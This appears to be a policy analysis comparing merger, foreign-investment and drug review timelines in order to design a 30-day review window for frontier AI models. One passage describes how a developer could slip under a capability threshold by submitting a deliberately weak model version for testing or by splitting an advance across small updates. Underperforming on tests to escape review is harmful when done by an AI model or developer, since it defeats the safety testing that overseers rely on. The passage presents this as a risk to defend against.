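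Companies reported 2,006 deals in fiscal 2025, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The agencies opened a preliminary investigation into about 10 percent of them. In 41 cases, or about 2 percent, they sent a "second request", a demand for more documents that keeps the deal on hold.

The mattress maker Tempur Sealy received a second request when it tried to buy the retailer Mattress Firm for $4 billion. The table compares the time each stage took with the time the law allows, using dates from A&O Shearman's *Federal Trade Commission Unanimously Votes To Block Vertical Mattress Merger* (2024).

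| Stage | Legal limit | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Filing (October 2022) to second request (16 December 2022) | 30 days | 46 to 76 days |
| Second request to the companies' statement that they had complied (20 November 2023) | None | 339 days |
| Statement of compliance to the FTC's lawsuit (2 July 2024) | 30 days | 225 days |

The second request came at least 46 days after the filing, too late for the first 30-day window, so the companies had probably withdrawn and resubmitted the filing, which restarts the clock.

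Answering the request then took 11 months. Complying with a second request can cost millions of dollars in legal fees, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Significant Federal Merger Enforcement Developments*. The agency decides how much to ask for and the companies decide how fast to produce it, so outsiders can seldom tell which side caused a delay.

The last 30 days begin when the companies certify that they have complied, which gives them a reason to certify too early. In November 2024 the DOJ sued over an allegedly false certificate in UnitedHealth's purchase of Amedisys, a home health company. The settlement included a $1.1 million penalty for Amedisys.

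Tempur Sealy could have completed its purchase in late December 2023 unless the FTC sued. It was still waiting in July, presumably because of a timing agreement, in which merging companies promise not to close their deal before a certain date. *After Responding to the Second Request*, a chapter written for merger lawyers, explains that agency staff commonly ask for such promises and that companies may refuse. Until the companies agree, staff must plan to finish investigating within the legal limit in case they need to sue. If a company refuses, investigators may therefore be busy preparing a case against it and have little time to hear its arguments.

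An agency might not act until the last day, even when it has more than a year. Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart valves, agreed in July 2024 to buy a smaller company, JenaValve. The FTC (2025) sued on 6 August 2025, telling the court that the companies would otherwise be free to complete the deal after 11:59 that night. A judge blocked the deal in January 2026, about 18 months after the companies signed it.

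### How 60 days become ten months

The nine significant US merger investigations that ended in the first half of 2026 lasted an average of 9.9 months from the announcement of the deal, according to *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), a survey by the law firm Dechert. The average for 2025 was a record 12.3 months, according to the firm's *DAMITT 2025 Review*.

Another law firm's survey, Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), includes investigations that ended without any official statement. Their average length was regularly below eight months before 2015, was above 12 months by 2025, and was 9.1 months in the first half of 2026. The two 30-day limits didn't change between 2015 and 2025, so the extra months must have come from the parts of the process that the law doesn't limit.

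These surveys generally count from the signing or announcement of a deal, so they include the time companies spend preparing their forms. They can also miss part of the review. Tempur Sealy filed in October 2022 and disclosed the filing in an announcement the following May, so a count from that announcement would leave out the first seven months.

Both firms credit the Trump administration with speeding up investigations, though the 2026 averages rest on few cases and the agencies had already cleared a backlog of old ones. The DOJ has since published a model timing agreement for faster reviews. Under it, companies first hand over the documents most likely to settle the case, and about five weeks later officials decide whether to close, narrow or continue the investigation. Akin doubts that this will save companies much work, because the DOJ can still demand everything else.

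The agencies can also end the first 30 days early if they have no concerns. They granted 861 of 1,133 requests for early clearance in fiscal 2020 but none of 780 in fiscal 2023, because the Biden administration had stopped the practice. For several years, companies with harmless deals had to wait the full 30 days. The second Trump administration resumed early clearance, granting 265 of 911 requests in fiscal 2025.

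The same could happen under Executive Order 14409, because nothing in it requires officials to tell a developer when they have finished early.

### Why companies volunteer for more delay

Near the end of the first 30 days, officials may have one or two questions left that they could answer in a few more weeks. The law does not let them extend the window, so they have to send a second request or let the deal go ahead. But the buyer can give them another 30 days by withdrawing its filing and submitting it again, which lawyers call "pull and refile".

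The FTC's *Tips on Withdrawing and Refiling an HSR Premerger Notification Filing* (2025) sets out the rules. A buyer can withdraw and refile once without paying another filing fee, provided the deal has not changed materially. It must withdraw before the initial waiting period ends and before a second request arrives, then refile within two business days with updated documents and a new sworn statement. Companies can also withdraw at other times, even after a second request, but if they still want the deal they must submit new filings and pay a new fee, as the FTC explained when it adopted the rule in 2013.

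Volunteering for a delay makes sense because a second request adds a much longer one. If refiling adds one month and a second request would add eight, a company that cares only about time should refile when doing so lowers the chance of a second request by more than 12.5 percentage points. Because a second request also brings legal fees, refiling is worthwhile at an even smaller reduction.

In a blog post on refiling, the FTC wrote that the extra time had "at times" let staff avoid a second request, and that it could at least help narrow one. The FTC also warned companies that refiling only postpones the decision and guarantees nothing. The post didn't include a figure for how often refiling leads to clearance. In fiscal 2025 the agencies opened 189 preliminary investigations and sent 41 second requests, so roughly four in five investigations ended without one. But these figures don't separate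 deals whose buyers refiled from the rest, so they can't show whether refiling helped.

Unlike the FDA in the thalidomide review, merger officials cannot restart the clock themselves, so they cannot prolong the first stage because they are behind. They can, however, press a company to restart it by refiling, since they can let the company know that a second request is likely. Companies also refile in foreign investment screening.

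An AI developer can already do something similar by postponing its planned release, which gives reviewers more time. But a merging company knows what it is trying to avoid and that officials must decide by the end of the new window, while the AI order gives a developer neither assurance.

### The months before an EU filing

The European Commission's 25-working-day clock starts only once it has a complete notification, so companies have a strong reason to use pre-filing talks to find out what officials will consider complete.

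Two deals that the Commission cleared in spring 2026 with remedies (changes to the deal, such as selling a factory) show how much time can pass before the clock starts. The investment firm Carlyle bought BASF's coatings business, and the building materials company Holcim bought its competitor Xella. Both sets of companies signed in October 2025 and notified the Commission the following April, according to Dechert. Each formal review then took the 35 working days allowed for deals with remedies, or about seven weeks. The whole process lasted about 7.8 months from announcement to decision, so the official clock ran for only about a fifth of it. The companies presumably spent the earlier months preparing documents and talking with the Commission.

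Dechert regards these two cases as unusually fast, partly because selling a single business or factory solved the problem in each. Similar cases averaged 11.9 months in 2025, compared with 7.3 months between 2011 and 2016. Companies waited an average of 5.3 more months after the decision in cases from 2019 to 2025 where the Commission required them to find a buyer for the business they were selling before they could close the main deal.

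Some companies in Europe also pull and refile their merger notifications. Dechert's *DAMITT Q3 2023* noted that the practice had returned in significant first-stage cases and that these cases were taking 12.5 months on average. It questioned whether the formal first stage was long enough for deals that need remedies.

Simple deals move much faster. A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane*, a survey of merger reviews in several jurisdictions, found that unconditional first-stage clearances took an average of 18 working days in 2025, while those with conditions took 66.

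Pre-filing talks let companies fix gaps in their documents without a formal rejection. But the talks have no fixed end, and a company that wants a friendly review may hesitate to insist on filing. The talks also make an agency's reviews look shorter than they were for applicants. An agency that measured only from the formal filing would report seven weeks for the Carlyle and Holcim reviews.

The same problem could easily arise in AI review. Officials could meet a 30-day limit every time by telling developers informally to come back when they were better prepared. Detecting this would require a record of when a developer first contacted the government about a model, as well as when the 30 days officially began.

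### Asking for more information at the start

An agency can require a fuller filing instead of holding long talks beforehand. The US merger agencies tried this in February 2025, when they replaced a form that had changed little since 1978. They had proposed 34 new categories of information and, after companies objected, settled on about 20. The new form required more information about the deal, the companies' structure and the markets in which they competed. The agencies expected this information to help them spot problems within the first 30 days.

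Many companies seem to have filed early so they could use the old form. They reported 213 deals in February 2025, the month the new form took effect, and only 75 in March, compared with 139 and 123 in the same months of 2024. The two-month totals were similar, at 288 in 2025 and 262 in 2024, which suggests that the timing of filings changed more than their number. A government that announces stricter AI review rules in advance should expect some developers to bring releases forward too.

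Whether the new form improved the reviews is much less clear. The share of deals that received a second request fell from 3.0 percent in fiscal 2024 to 2.1 percent in fiscal 2025, which would fit with officials getting answers sooner. But the share was also 2.1 percent in fiscal 2023, under the old form, and a new administration took office during fiscal 2025. Akin notes that companies typically needed longer to prepare the new filings, so at least some of the work moved to before the clock started, and the total time may not have fallen.

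The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued over the form, and in February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck it down. The court held that the FTC had not shown that the form's benefits would reasonably outweigh its costs, and had not backed up its argument that the form would catch more illegal mergers or save staff time. In March an appeals court refused to keep the form in force during the appeal, and the agencies went back to the old one. According to Collins, the appeal is on hold until the end of 2026 while the agencies consider a replacement. They had not proposed one by 11 August, though merger lawyers expect many of the 2025 questions to return.

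AI officials could make a stronger case for a detailed filing, because much of what they would ask for, such as the developer's own test results and descriptions of its safeguards, already exists by the time a model is nearly ready. They should still record which answers reviewers actually use, since the FTC lost partly because it lacked that kind of evidence.

### Staying below the reporting threshold

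A company can avoid the clock if its deal is too small to report. In 2001 the United States raised the minimum size for reporting from $15 million to $50 million, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) uses this change to study what happens when companies no longer have to report a merger to the agencies.

The study uses difference-in-differences, which here means measuring how the newly exempt deals changed after 2001 and subtracting the change over the same period among deals that the new threshold did not affect. This removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny.

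The agencies could still have investigated those mergers, because the threshold determines only which deals companies must report, but they hardly ever did so without the reports. The same could happen with AI, where the government has strong powers such as export controls but relies on developers to come forward voluntarily.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that the study did not measure the effects on competition. More mergers between competitors do not necessarily mean higher prices or worse products, and some of the mergers may have made companies more efficient.

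Research on American dialysis clinics partly answers this objection. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, clinic mergers that were exempt from reporting almost entirely escaped enforcement, reduced local competition and lowered the quality of care. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have cost $10 million and produced benefits of about $2 billion. Patients need dialysis close to home, so even a small merger can remove most of their choice. Reporting small deals could bring much smaller benefits in other industries.

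Companies sometimes design a deal to fit under the threshold. The day before Edwards agreed to buy JenaValve, it bought JC Medical, the only other company testing a similar heart valve in US clinical trials. The price was $115 million plus later payments, and the threshold was $119.5 million. Edwards also agreed to invest $25 million in the seller, which the FTC argued took the deal's true value above the threshold. PYMNTS reported that an Edwards executive, asked whether the purchase had needed a review, allegedly replied, "Nope below the threshold! Intentional". Edwards and the seller agreed to pay $12 million in penalties but denied wrongdoing.

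The penalty was the largest ever for failing to file, but it was only about a tenth of JC Medical's initial price. A company that expected to lose a much larger deal if it was reviewed might still risk the penalty.

For AI models, the threshold is a level of capability. A developer could stay below it by training a model less on hacking, which would be a good result if it made the model safer. The developer could also submit a version that performs poorly in the tests and improve it after release, or spread a large advance over several small updates. Keeping the threshold classified, as the US government does, makes it harder for developers to aim just below it.

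Merger law deals with avoidance of review by assessing related transactions together, based on their substance. Reviewers of AI models could do the same by counting a series of updates as one change and testing a model with the tools its developer plans to add.

### Mistakes and the effect of the clock

Akin identified the outcomes of 16 second-request investigations that ended in the first half of 2026. Seven ended in settlements, seven ended with the agencies letting the deal close without one, and two ended when the companies abandoned the deal. Where the agencies asked for no changes after months of investigation, some of the delay may have been needless, though officials could not have known that when they began. Companies may have changed some of the deals that closed without a formal settlement. In fiscal 2025, four companies or groups of companies restructured their deals after the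 DOJ raised concerns.

Courts provide a check on some refusals. In March 2025 the FTC sued to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. A judge refused to block the purchase that November, according to GTCR's *Respondents' Motion to Withdraw* (2025). The ruling could mean that the FTC had tried to stop an acceptable deal. The FTC may still have been right about the deal as first proposed, because the lawsuit prompted the companies to sell part of a competing coatings business, according to the agency's annual report.

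Other deals end before a judge can rule. In March 2025, the eye-care company Alcon announced that it would buy LENSAR, which makes lasers for cataract surgery, for up to about $430 million. The FTC sent a second request in May, as PYMNTS reported, and Alcon abandoned the deal in March 2026. Its chief executive blamed the delay and cost of the review, while the FTC said the deal would have combined the two most significant companies in the market, according to MedTech Dive. The review may have prevented a harmful merger without a trial, but if the FTC was wrong, the delay had the same effect as wrongly blocking the deal, and Alcon never got a decision it could challenge.

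Occasionally a possible false clearance is revealed when another authority disagrees with the decision. In 2026 the DOJ cleared Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery after eight months, concluding that it would create a stronger competitor to the largest streaming services. A coalition of states then sued to block it. More time would not necessarily have resolved the disagreement, since officials can study the same deal for months and still disagree about its likely effects.

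These cases don't show how many mistakes the time limits cause. Wollmann's study and the dialysis research compare mergers that companies had to report with those they didn't have to report, so they are evidence for having a review at all. Neither estimates whether officials would make fewer mistakes with 60 days for the first stage than with 30. Comparing short investigations with long ones wouldn't settle this either, because difficult deals take longer to investigate, just as difficult drugs take longer to review.

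## Planning for cases that do not fit the window: the evidence from investment screening

Officials who screen foreign investment also get cases they cannot finish in time, and their work resembles AI review more closely than merger or drug review does. CFIUS, the US committee that screens these investments, has nine voting members, including the Treasury, which chairs it, and the departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security. Frontier AI review also requires the NSA and several other agencies to work together. CFIUS relies partly on secret intelligence, and most companies file voluntarily. Until 2018 its first stage lasted 30 days, the same as the limit for frontier AI.

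### From draft notice to presidential decision

A company usually starts by sending the committee a draft notice that describes the buyer, the American business and the deal. Officials comment on the draft, the company files a formal notice, and the 45-day review starts only after officials accept it. In 2025 officials took an average of 5.35 working days to comment on the draft and 3.44 to accept the formal notice, according to CFIUS's annual report for that year. Neither figure includes the time companies spent answering the comments.

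During the review, the Treasury works with other agencies that know the industry. Intelligence officials assess the threat from the buyer, and the committee considers how much harm the buyer could do through this business. If the members agree no concern remains, they clear the deal. Otherwise they can open an investigation of up to 45 days. Deals that involve critical infrastructure or give a foreign government control go to investigation unless officials decide they are harmless.

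Officials can negotiate conditions with the companies, such as keeping certain equipment in the United States or limiting who has access to sensitive data. If conditions would not solve the problem, the committee can send the case to the President, but many companies give up before then. Of the notices filed in 2025, companies abandoned seven because of security objections, and the President prohibited the deals in two.

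For a simple deal, a company can file a short form called a declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days. The committee can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start its own review or reply that it cannot decide from the short form. In 2025 it cleared 92 of 140 declarations and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. A company that files a declaration but still needs a full review loses about a month before the 45-day review begins.

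Officials use nearly all the time they have, even for easy cases. In 2025, the average declaration took 30.1 days against a limit of 30, and the average notice cleared in the first stage took 45.4 days against a limit of 45. The averages can exceed the limits because a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next working day. Officials could not have finished many cases early with averages this close to the limits.

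### What a 30-day first stage did to the reviewers

*Defense Trade* (2005) examined how the agencies coped with the original 30-day limit, which dated from a 1988 law known as Exon-Florio. For the report, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, interviewed officials from the five most active departments and studied nine deals in depth.

In practice, the agencies had less than 30 days. The committee's guidelines told members to raise any concerns by day 23, so that senior officials had time to decide whether to open an investigation. Notices also took time to reach the people who could assess them. The Defense Department's lead office sent each notice to 12 other offices, and in one case, one of them sent it to four more. A defence official said analysts had three to ten days to study a deal. In one case, the Department of Homeland Security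 could not respond in time.

A 30-day AI review that involved several agencies could easily lose a week in the same way. That would leave testers 23 calendar days, less than the EU's benchmark of 20 working days (about four weeks) for an evaluation.

The law allowed another 45 days for an investigation, but officials rarely used them. Between 1997 and 2004 the committee received 470 notices and opened eight investigations. Treasury officials feared that news of an investigation would make a deal look suspect and push down the company's share price. The Treasury office that supported the committee was also responsible for promoting open investment.

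The committee had also set the standard for opening an investigation almost as high as the legal test for blocking a deal. Officials had to find it likely that credible evidence of a threat existed and that no other law could deal with it. Defense officials objected that the 45-day investigation was meant to establish whether those conditions were met.

When agencies needed more time, the committee generally suggested that the company withdraw its notice and refile, as companies also do in merger review. Companies that had not yet completed their deals refiled within four months. Those that already owned the American business had less reason to hurry. One took nine months to refile, another took a year, and two never did. One of the two that never refiled had bought an internet backbone company, and the committee had let it withdraw because officials were busy with another high-profile deal.

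The Treasury disputed much of this. It said that members reached every decision by consensus, and that its guidelines did not allow withdrawals as a way to gain time. But GAO had found letters in five cases that gave the government's need for more time as the reason for withdrawing. The Treasury also said that the committee had completed 1,535 of 1,560 reviews within 30 days. GAO suggested that Congress combine the two stages into a single 75-day period. The Treasury replied that this would delay harmless deals and might discourage companies from filing. The Justice Department wrote separately that any extra time for gathering intelligence would help.

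The Treasury's figure shows that the committee finished on time, but it is weak evidence that 30 days was enough. If opening a second stage embarrasses a company, officials have a reason to finish in the first stage even if they are not satisfied. A second stage for AI review would work better if officials could open it because they needed more time, without having to find that a model was probably dangerous.

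By 2016 officials were much more willing to investigate. Congress had rewritten the law in 2007, after an outcry over a Dubai company's purchase of operations at six American ports. The first stage still lasted 30 days, but 79 of the 172 notices in 2016 (46 percent) went to investigation, compared with less than 2 percent in the earlier period GAO examined. So the share of cases that went to a second stage depended at least as much on the rules for opening one and officials' willingness to do so as on the length of the first stage.

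Most of the officials interviewed for GAO's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2018) said they almost always finished within the time limits, and that refiling gave them flexibility when they could not. But notices rose by 55 percent between 2011 and 2016, while staff rose by only 11 percent, from 82 to 91. Several officials said they had too little time to check whether companies were keeping to their conditions, or to look for risky deals that nobody had reported. Neither task had a deadline, so Gersen and O'Connell's warning about deadlines would lead us to expect their neglect.

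### Did 45 days work better?

Outside experts told GAO that some cases needed more time, and a few suggested longer limits for complex deals only. In August 2018 Congress instead extended the first stage to 45 days for every notice.

The table covers notices over 11 years. Most figures come from CFIUS, including its report for 2024. The refiling figures for earlier years come from GAO, a commentary by lawyers titled *CFIUS 2016-2017 Annual Report*, Covington's *CFIUS Annual Report Shows Transactions Facing Longer Road to Approval* (2023) and Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). For 2019 and 2020, the last column gives an upper limit, because a company can refile only a notice it has withdrawn.

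| Year | Notices | Went to investigation | Withdrawn | Withdrawn and refiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 143 | 47% | 9% | 6% |
| 2016 | 172 | 46% | 16% | 9% |
| 2017 | 237 | 73% | 31% | 19% |
| 2018 | 229 | 69% | 29% | About 20% |
| 2019 | 231 | 49% | 13% | At most 13% |
| 2020 | 187 | 47% | 16% | At most 16% |
| 2021 | 272 | 48% | 27% | 23% |
| 2022 | 286 | 57% | 31% | 24% |
| 2023 | 233 | 55% | 24% | 18% |
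| 2024 | 209 | 56% | 23% | 20% |
| 2025 | 207 | 55% | 29% | 25% |

From 2011 to 2016, under the 30-day limit, 42 percent of notices went to investigation. From 2019 to 2025, under the 45-day limit, 52 percent did. The change seemed to work at first, because the share fell from 69 percent in 2018 to 49 percent in 2019 and refiling fell too, but 2017 and 2018 were unusual years. The lawyers' commentary suggests that in 2017 some companies may have refiled to wait for the new Trump administration to fill senior posts.

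The cases probably became harder. Officials told GAO in 2018 that they were seeing more complex technology and ownership structures. Companies have also been able to file declarations since a pilot programme began in November 2018, according to JD Supra's *CFIUS Annual Report*. This removed many simple deals from the notices. Even more cases might have overrun without the extra 15 days, but nobody can tell from these figures how many.

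The longer limit also probably makes many harmless deals wait two weeks longer than they did before 2018, because officials now take about 45 days to review notices that raise no lasting concern. The parties to some of these deals avoid the extra wait by filing a declaration instead of a notice.

### Why companies still refile

Refiling has become more common even though the law now allows 90 days for the two stages together, up from 75. In 2025 companies withdrew 61 notices, 58 of them after an investigation had begun. (Some law firms report only the 58.) Companies refiled 51 of the 61 and abandoned the other ten, three of them for commercial reasons.

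In most of the 2025 withdrawals, the committee had told the companies that their deal posed a risk, and the companies wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions. A longer first stage helps little in these cases, because much of the delay comes from negotiation after officials have identified the problem. The same could happen in an AI review if testers found a weakness in the second week and the developer spent the next month arguing about the remedy.

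The committee can extend an investigation by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, and did so for eight notices in 2025 and two in 2024. Refiling was about six times as common as extension in 2025, presumably because it is available in ordinary cases and gives both sides up to 90 more days. But it is poorly suited to a company that needs only three more weeks, since officials have to open a new case and repeat the review.

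Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since 2022, allows extra time without restarting the review. Ministers have 30 working days to decide whether to examine a deal closely. A close examination can take another 30 working days, plus 45 more if they see a risk that needs further study. The clock stops while they wait for information they have formally demanded. If they still need time to settle the remedy, they can agree in writing with the buyer to extend the review. The case keeps its original starting date, so anyone can work out how long it took in total. Britain also reviews deals on a large scale. Linklaters' *Slowing Down in More Ways than One*, an analysis of CFIUS's 2022 figures, noted that the new systems in Britain and several other European countries had quickly come to review many more deals.

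### How refiling distorts the statistics

When a company refiles, CFIUS counts a second notice and can count a second investigation for the same deal. Companies refiled 37 of the 2025 notices within the same year, so the year's 207 notices concerned about 170 deals. Linklaters estimated that the 440 notices and declarations of 2022 concerned 321 separate deals.

Double counting can also mislead people about where the investment comes from. Chinese investors filed the most notices in 2025, with 33, but when CFIUS counted each deal once, investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada ranked above them. Mondaq's *CFIUS Trends, Tactics and Transformations from the 2024 Annual Report* reports the same pattern for 2024.

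The committee reports that in 2025 it cleared 67 percent of transactions in the first stage, within 30 days for declarations and 45 for notices. Counting every filing, the share was at most 52 percent. Of the 207 notices, 114 went to investigation and companies withdrew three before that point, so the committee cleared at most 90 in the first stage. Adding the 92 cleared declarations gives at most 182 of 347 filings.

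The committee probably counted deals instead of filings. Excluding the 37 notices refiled within the year and the 36 declarations that led to a request for a full notice leaves 274 filings, and 182 is 66 percent of 274. If the committee counted this way, some of the deals it counted as cleared in the first stage may be ones that had already been investigated under an earlier filing and were cleared within 45 days of refiling.

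Reported durations understate how long companies wait when they withdraw and refile. Suppose a company withdraws its notice on day 85, refiles the next day and gets clearance 45 days later. It has spent 130 days under review, but the statistics record one withdrawn notice and one 45-day review. In 2025 the median case that ended in investigation took 91 days by the committee's count, which is about as long as a single filing can last without an extension. The figure therefore can't include the time that refiled cases spent under earlier notices.

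### When the government shuts down

The committee's figures also leave out days when the clock stopped because Congress had not passed funding. For some cases filed in 2025, the clock stopped for more than 120 days in total. All agencies lost funding from 1 October to 12 November 2025 (43 days), and some lost it again for four days at the start of February 2026. From 14 February to 30 April (76 days), only parts of the Department of Homeland Security lacked funding, but the deadlines stopped for the whole committee.

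If officials used the full 90 days, a company whose 90 days began on 1 December 2025 would have waited until 19 May 2026. That is 170 days, but the official figure would be 90. Officials also could not accept new notices as usual during the lapses, which added a delay before the 90 days began.

Two of these three gaps were longer than the 30-day window for AI models, so an entire AI review could fall within a shutdown. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer could still release its model on the planned date, even if the testers had been furloughed throughout the window. If the law required approval instead, a shutdown could delay every new model. Pausing the clock is a reasonable compromise for a deal between two companies, but for AI it would work only if some testers kept working, because a partial shutdown can last for months.

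### A restart that crossed an election

In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel. The deal became an issue in the 2024 presidential campaign, and both main candidates opposed it. In September 2024, CFIUS let the companies withdraw and refile their notice, which moved the committee's deadline from that month to late December, after the 5 November election.

The committee's members disagreed about the risk, so it may simply have needed more time. But the restart also spared the administration a controversial decision just before the vote and gave the companies more time, during which the politics might change. A formal 15-day extension would not have done either.

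President Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025. President Trump then ordered a new review and allowed the deal that June, with conditions. CFIUS's 2025 report mentions, without naming the companies, a security agreement that followed a new review of a deal filed in 2024 and prohibited in 2025.

An AI developer and the officials reviewing its model might also want to avoid a decision at an awkward moment. If they can restart the review clock just by agreeing to, outsiders cannot tell whether they needed more evidence or wanted a more convenient date. Publishing a short reason for each extension would make it harder to hide a delay made for convenience, even if the evidence stayed secret.

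### What outsiders can learn about mistakes

Researchers could debate how many unsafe drugs the FDA had approved because later warnings and withdrawals were public. CFIUS has no comparable public record. With few exceptions, the law keeps even the existence of a filing confidential. Congress receives a classified version of the annual report, while the public version gives totals and general descriptions of the risks.

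Published audits do not provide a rate of false clearances or false refusals. GAO studied nine deals in 2005 but did not try to check whether the committee had reached the right conclusions. A 2024 GAO audit looked at how the agencies enforce the conditions they impose, and the published version omits what the Treasury considered sensitive. These audits can still reveal that officials were short of time or had no procedure for an important task.

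False clearances are especially hard to find, because officials seldom review a cleared deal again. The committee also misses some deals, and nobody outside the government knows how many of those are risky. In 2025 it examined 90 deals that nobody had notified to it and requested filings for nine, according to Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*.

Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, and Trump allowed it within six months. The opposite decisions do not prove that either president made a mistake, because both the conditions and the administration had changed. Biden may have refused an acceptable deal, or Trump may have allowed a harmful one, but the published record is not enough to tell which.

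More time would not resolve disagreements about what counts as a threat. In 2001 a foreign company bought an American maker of precision optics and chip-making equipment. The Defense and Commerce departments worried that technology used in reconnaissance satellites could reach hostile countries. Treasury officials told GAO that these were not national security concerns, partly because the buyer came from an allied country. The Treasury later said that the committee had fully investigated the deal and imposed extensive conditions. Even with access to every file, whether the committee was right would depend on how one defines national security.

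Testers can return to an AI model months later with better methods, provided that the developer has kept a copy. This gives AI reviewers an advantage over investment screeners, who cannot rerun a takeover to see what a buyer would have done under different conditions. After retesting models, testers could publish how often they found a serious capability that the original review had missed, without describing the capability or the test.

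## Setting the length of the window and the staff to match

Each extra day of review gives testers another chance to find a serious flaw, but it also delays users' access to a useful product. A short calculation shows how to weigh these effects and which facts the answer depends on.

### A formula for the best length

Let *q* be the chance that a new AI model has a serious flaw, such as a safeguard that attackers can easily get around, and let *H* be the harm in dollars if reviewers miss it. The expected harm without testing is then *qH*. Let *c* be what each day of delay costs society, and let *r* be the daily rate at which testing finds flaws. If *r* is 0.1, testers who have not yet found a flaw have roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding it each day.

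After *t* days, the chance that testers have still not found the flaw is e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718. The expected cost of a review of that length is

*qH* × e^(−*rt*) + *ct*

The first term is the expected harm from a flaw that gets through, which shrinks as testing goes on. The second is the cost of waiting, which grows by the same amount every day. The total is lowest when one more day of testing would prevent exactly as much expected harm as the day costs. That happens at

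*t* = ln(*rqH*/*c*) / *r*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *rqH* is smaller than *c*, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves.

The inputs below are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose *r* is 0.1 and *c* is $20 million. Testers then miss about 25 percent of flaws in a 14-day review, 5 percent in 30 days and 0.01 percent in 90 days. AI companies reportedly wanted 14 days, the May draft of the executive order had 90, and the version the President signed has 30. The table gives the expected cost of each length.

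| Expected harm without testing (*qH*) | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.53 billion | $0.65 billion | $1.80 billion | 16 days |
| $10 billion | $2.75 billion | $1.10 billion | $1.80 billion | 39 days |
| $100 billion | $24.9 billion | $5.6 billion | $1.8 billion | 62 days |

With these inputs, 14 days is the cheapest of the three lengths when *qH* is $1 billion, 30 days when it is $10 billion, and 90 days when it is $100 billion. Thirty days is cheapest whenever *qH* is between about $1.6 billion and $24 billion. If one model in a hundred had a serious flaw (*q* = 0.01), the harm from missing it (*H*) would have to be between about $160 billion and $2.4 trillion for 30 days to be cheapest.

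Two officials could therefore agree on how fast testers work and what a day's delay costs, and still want very different windows if one is worried about a bad month of hacking and the other about a catastrophe. So the dispute over the window's length is partly about how much harm a model could do, even though the people negotiating the executive order reportedly argued about release dates and China.

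The best length rises slowly with the stakes, by 23 days for each tenfold increase in *qH*. Nobody can estimate the harm precisely, but an official whose estimate is off by a factor of two will get the length wrong by only a week.

Suppose *r* doubles to 0.2, as it might with better staffing. When *qH* is $1 billion, the best length falls from 16 days to under 12, and the share of flaws missed falls from 20 percent to 10. The expected cost per model falls from about $520 million to $330 million. When *qH* is $10 billion, the best length falls from 39 days to 23, which would fit inside the present window. Officials who cannot get a longer window can therefore get some of the same benefit from faster testing.

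### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula treats every flaw as if testers would eventually find it. But some flaws appear only after release, when people connect the model to new tools or train it further. Suppose half of all flaws are like this and *qH* is $10 billion. Then $5 billion of expected harm remains however long the review lasts, and the best length falls from 39 days to 32.

The rate *r* also falls as testers run out of easy flaws. Suppose half the flaws are easy, with a rate of 0.2, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.02. A 30-day review would then miss 28 percent of flaws instead of 5 percent, and nearly all of the missed flaws would be hard ones. At *qH* of $10 billion, the best length doubles to about 80 days. At $1 billion, it drops from 16 days to 11, because the hard flaws are no longer worth waiting for. An agency that assumed its testers would keep finding problems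 at the first week's pace could badly underestimate how many a month of testing would miss.

The formula also counts only days of testing, so the time to set up access and software and to fix flaws has to be added to the best length.

Rivals change both *H* and *c*. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren and Nguyen note that researchers have used open models to reproduce the kind of reasoning Mythos uses to find software flaws. If attackers will be able to get the same ability elsewhere in two months, holding back one model prevents at most two months of harm. The cost of delay depends on who else has to wait. A developer that waits alone may lose customers, but competitors gain much of what it loses, so the cost to society is smaller than the cost to the company. If every American developer has to wait and Chinese developers do not, the US government may count the delay as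 a loss to national security.

Delaying the release of a model that is good at hacking can also help by giving defenders time to fix their software. Ferren reads the executive order as an attempt to give them that time. He doubts it will work well, since finding flaws is often the easy part and school districts and water plants struggle to install the fixes. The order's 30 days also come before the trusted partners get the model, so a longer review would make those defenders wait too.

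False refusals are missing from the formula altogether. More testing will produce more alarms, and some of them will be false.

### What faster drug approval gained and lost

Nobody has measured *c* for AI, but *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimates what Americans gained when the 1992 fee law shortened drug reviews. It puts the gain at $7 billion to $11 billion for drug companies and $7 billion to $20 billion for patients, or $14 billion to $31 billion in total. If a year of life is worth $100,000, the total is equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

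They compared this gain with the harm from drugs that the FDA approved under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons, which they estimated at no more than about 56,000 years of life lost. Even their lowest estimate of the gain was about two and a half times that.

The main objection is that Philipson and colleagues counted deaths using the reports of side effects that patients, doctors and companies send to the FDA. The agency warns against using these reports to calculate how often a drug causes harm. For some kinds of drugs, as many as 94 percent of side effects go unreported. Philipson and colleagues estimated from these reports that the painkiller Vioxx had caused 1,349 deaths.

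Graham and colleagues (2005) had used a better method. They compared heart attacks among patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider in California, who took Vioxx with those among patients who took similar painkillers. Scaling up the difference to all American prescriptions, they estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks, of which 44 percent would have been fatal. That makes roughly 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. If each death meant 16 lost years of life, as Philipson and colleagues assumed, Vioxx took between 630,000 and a million years of life, at least twice their highest estimate of the law's total gain.

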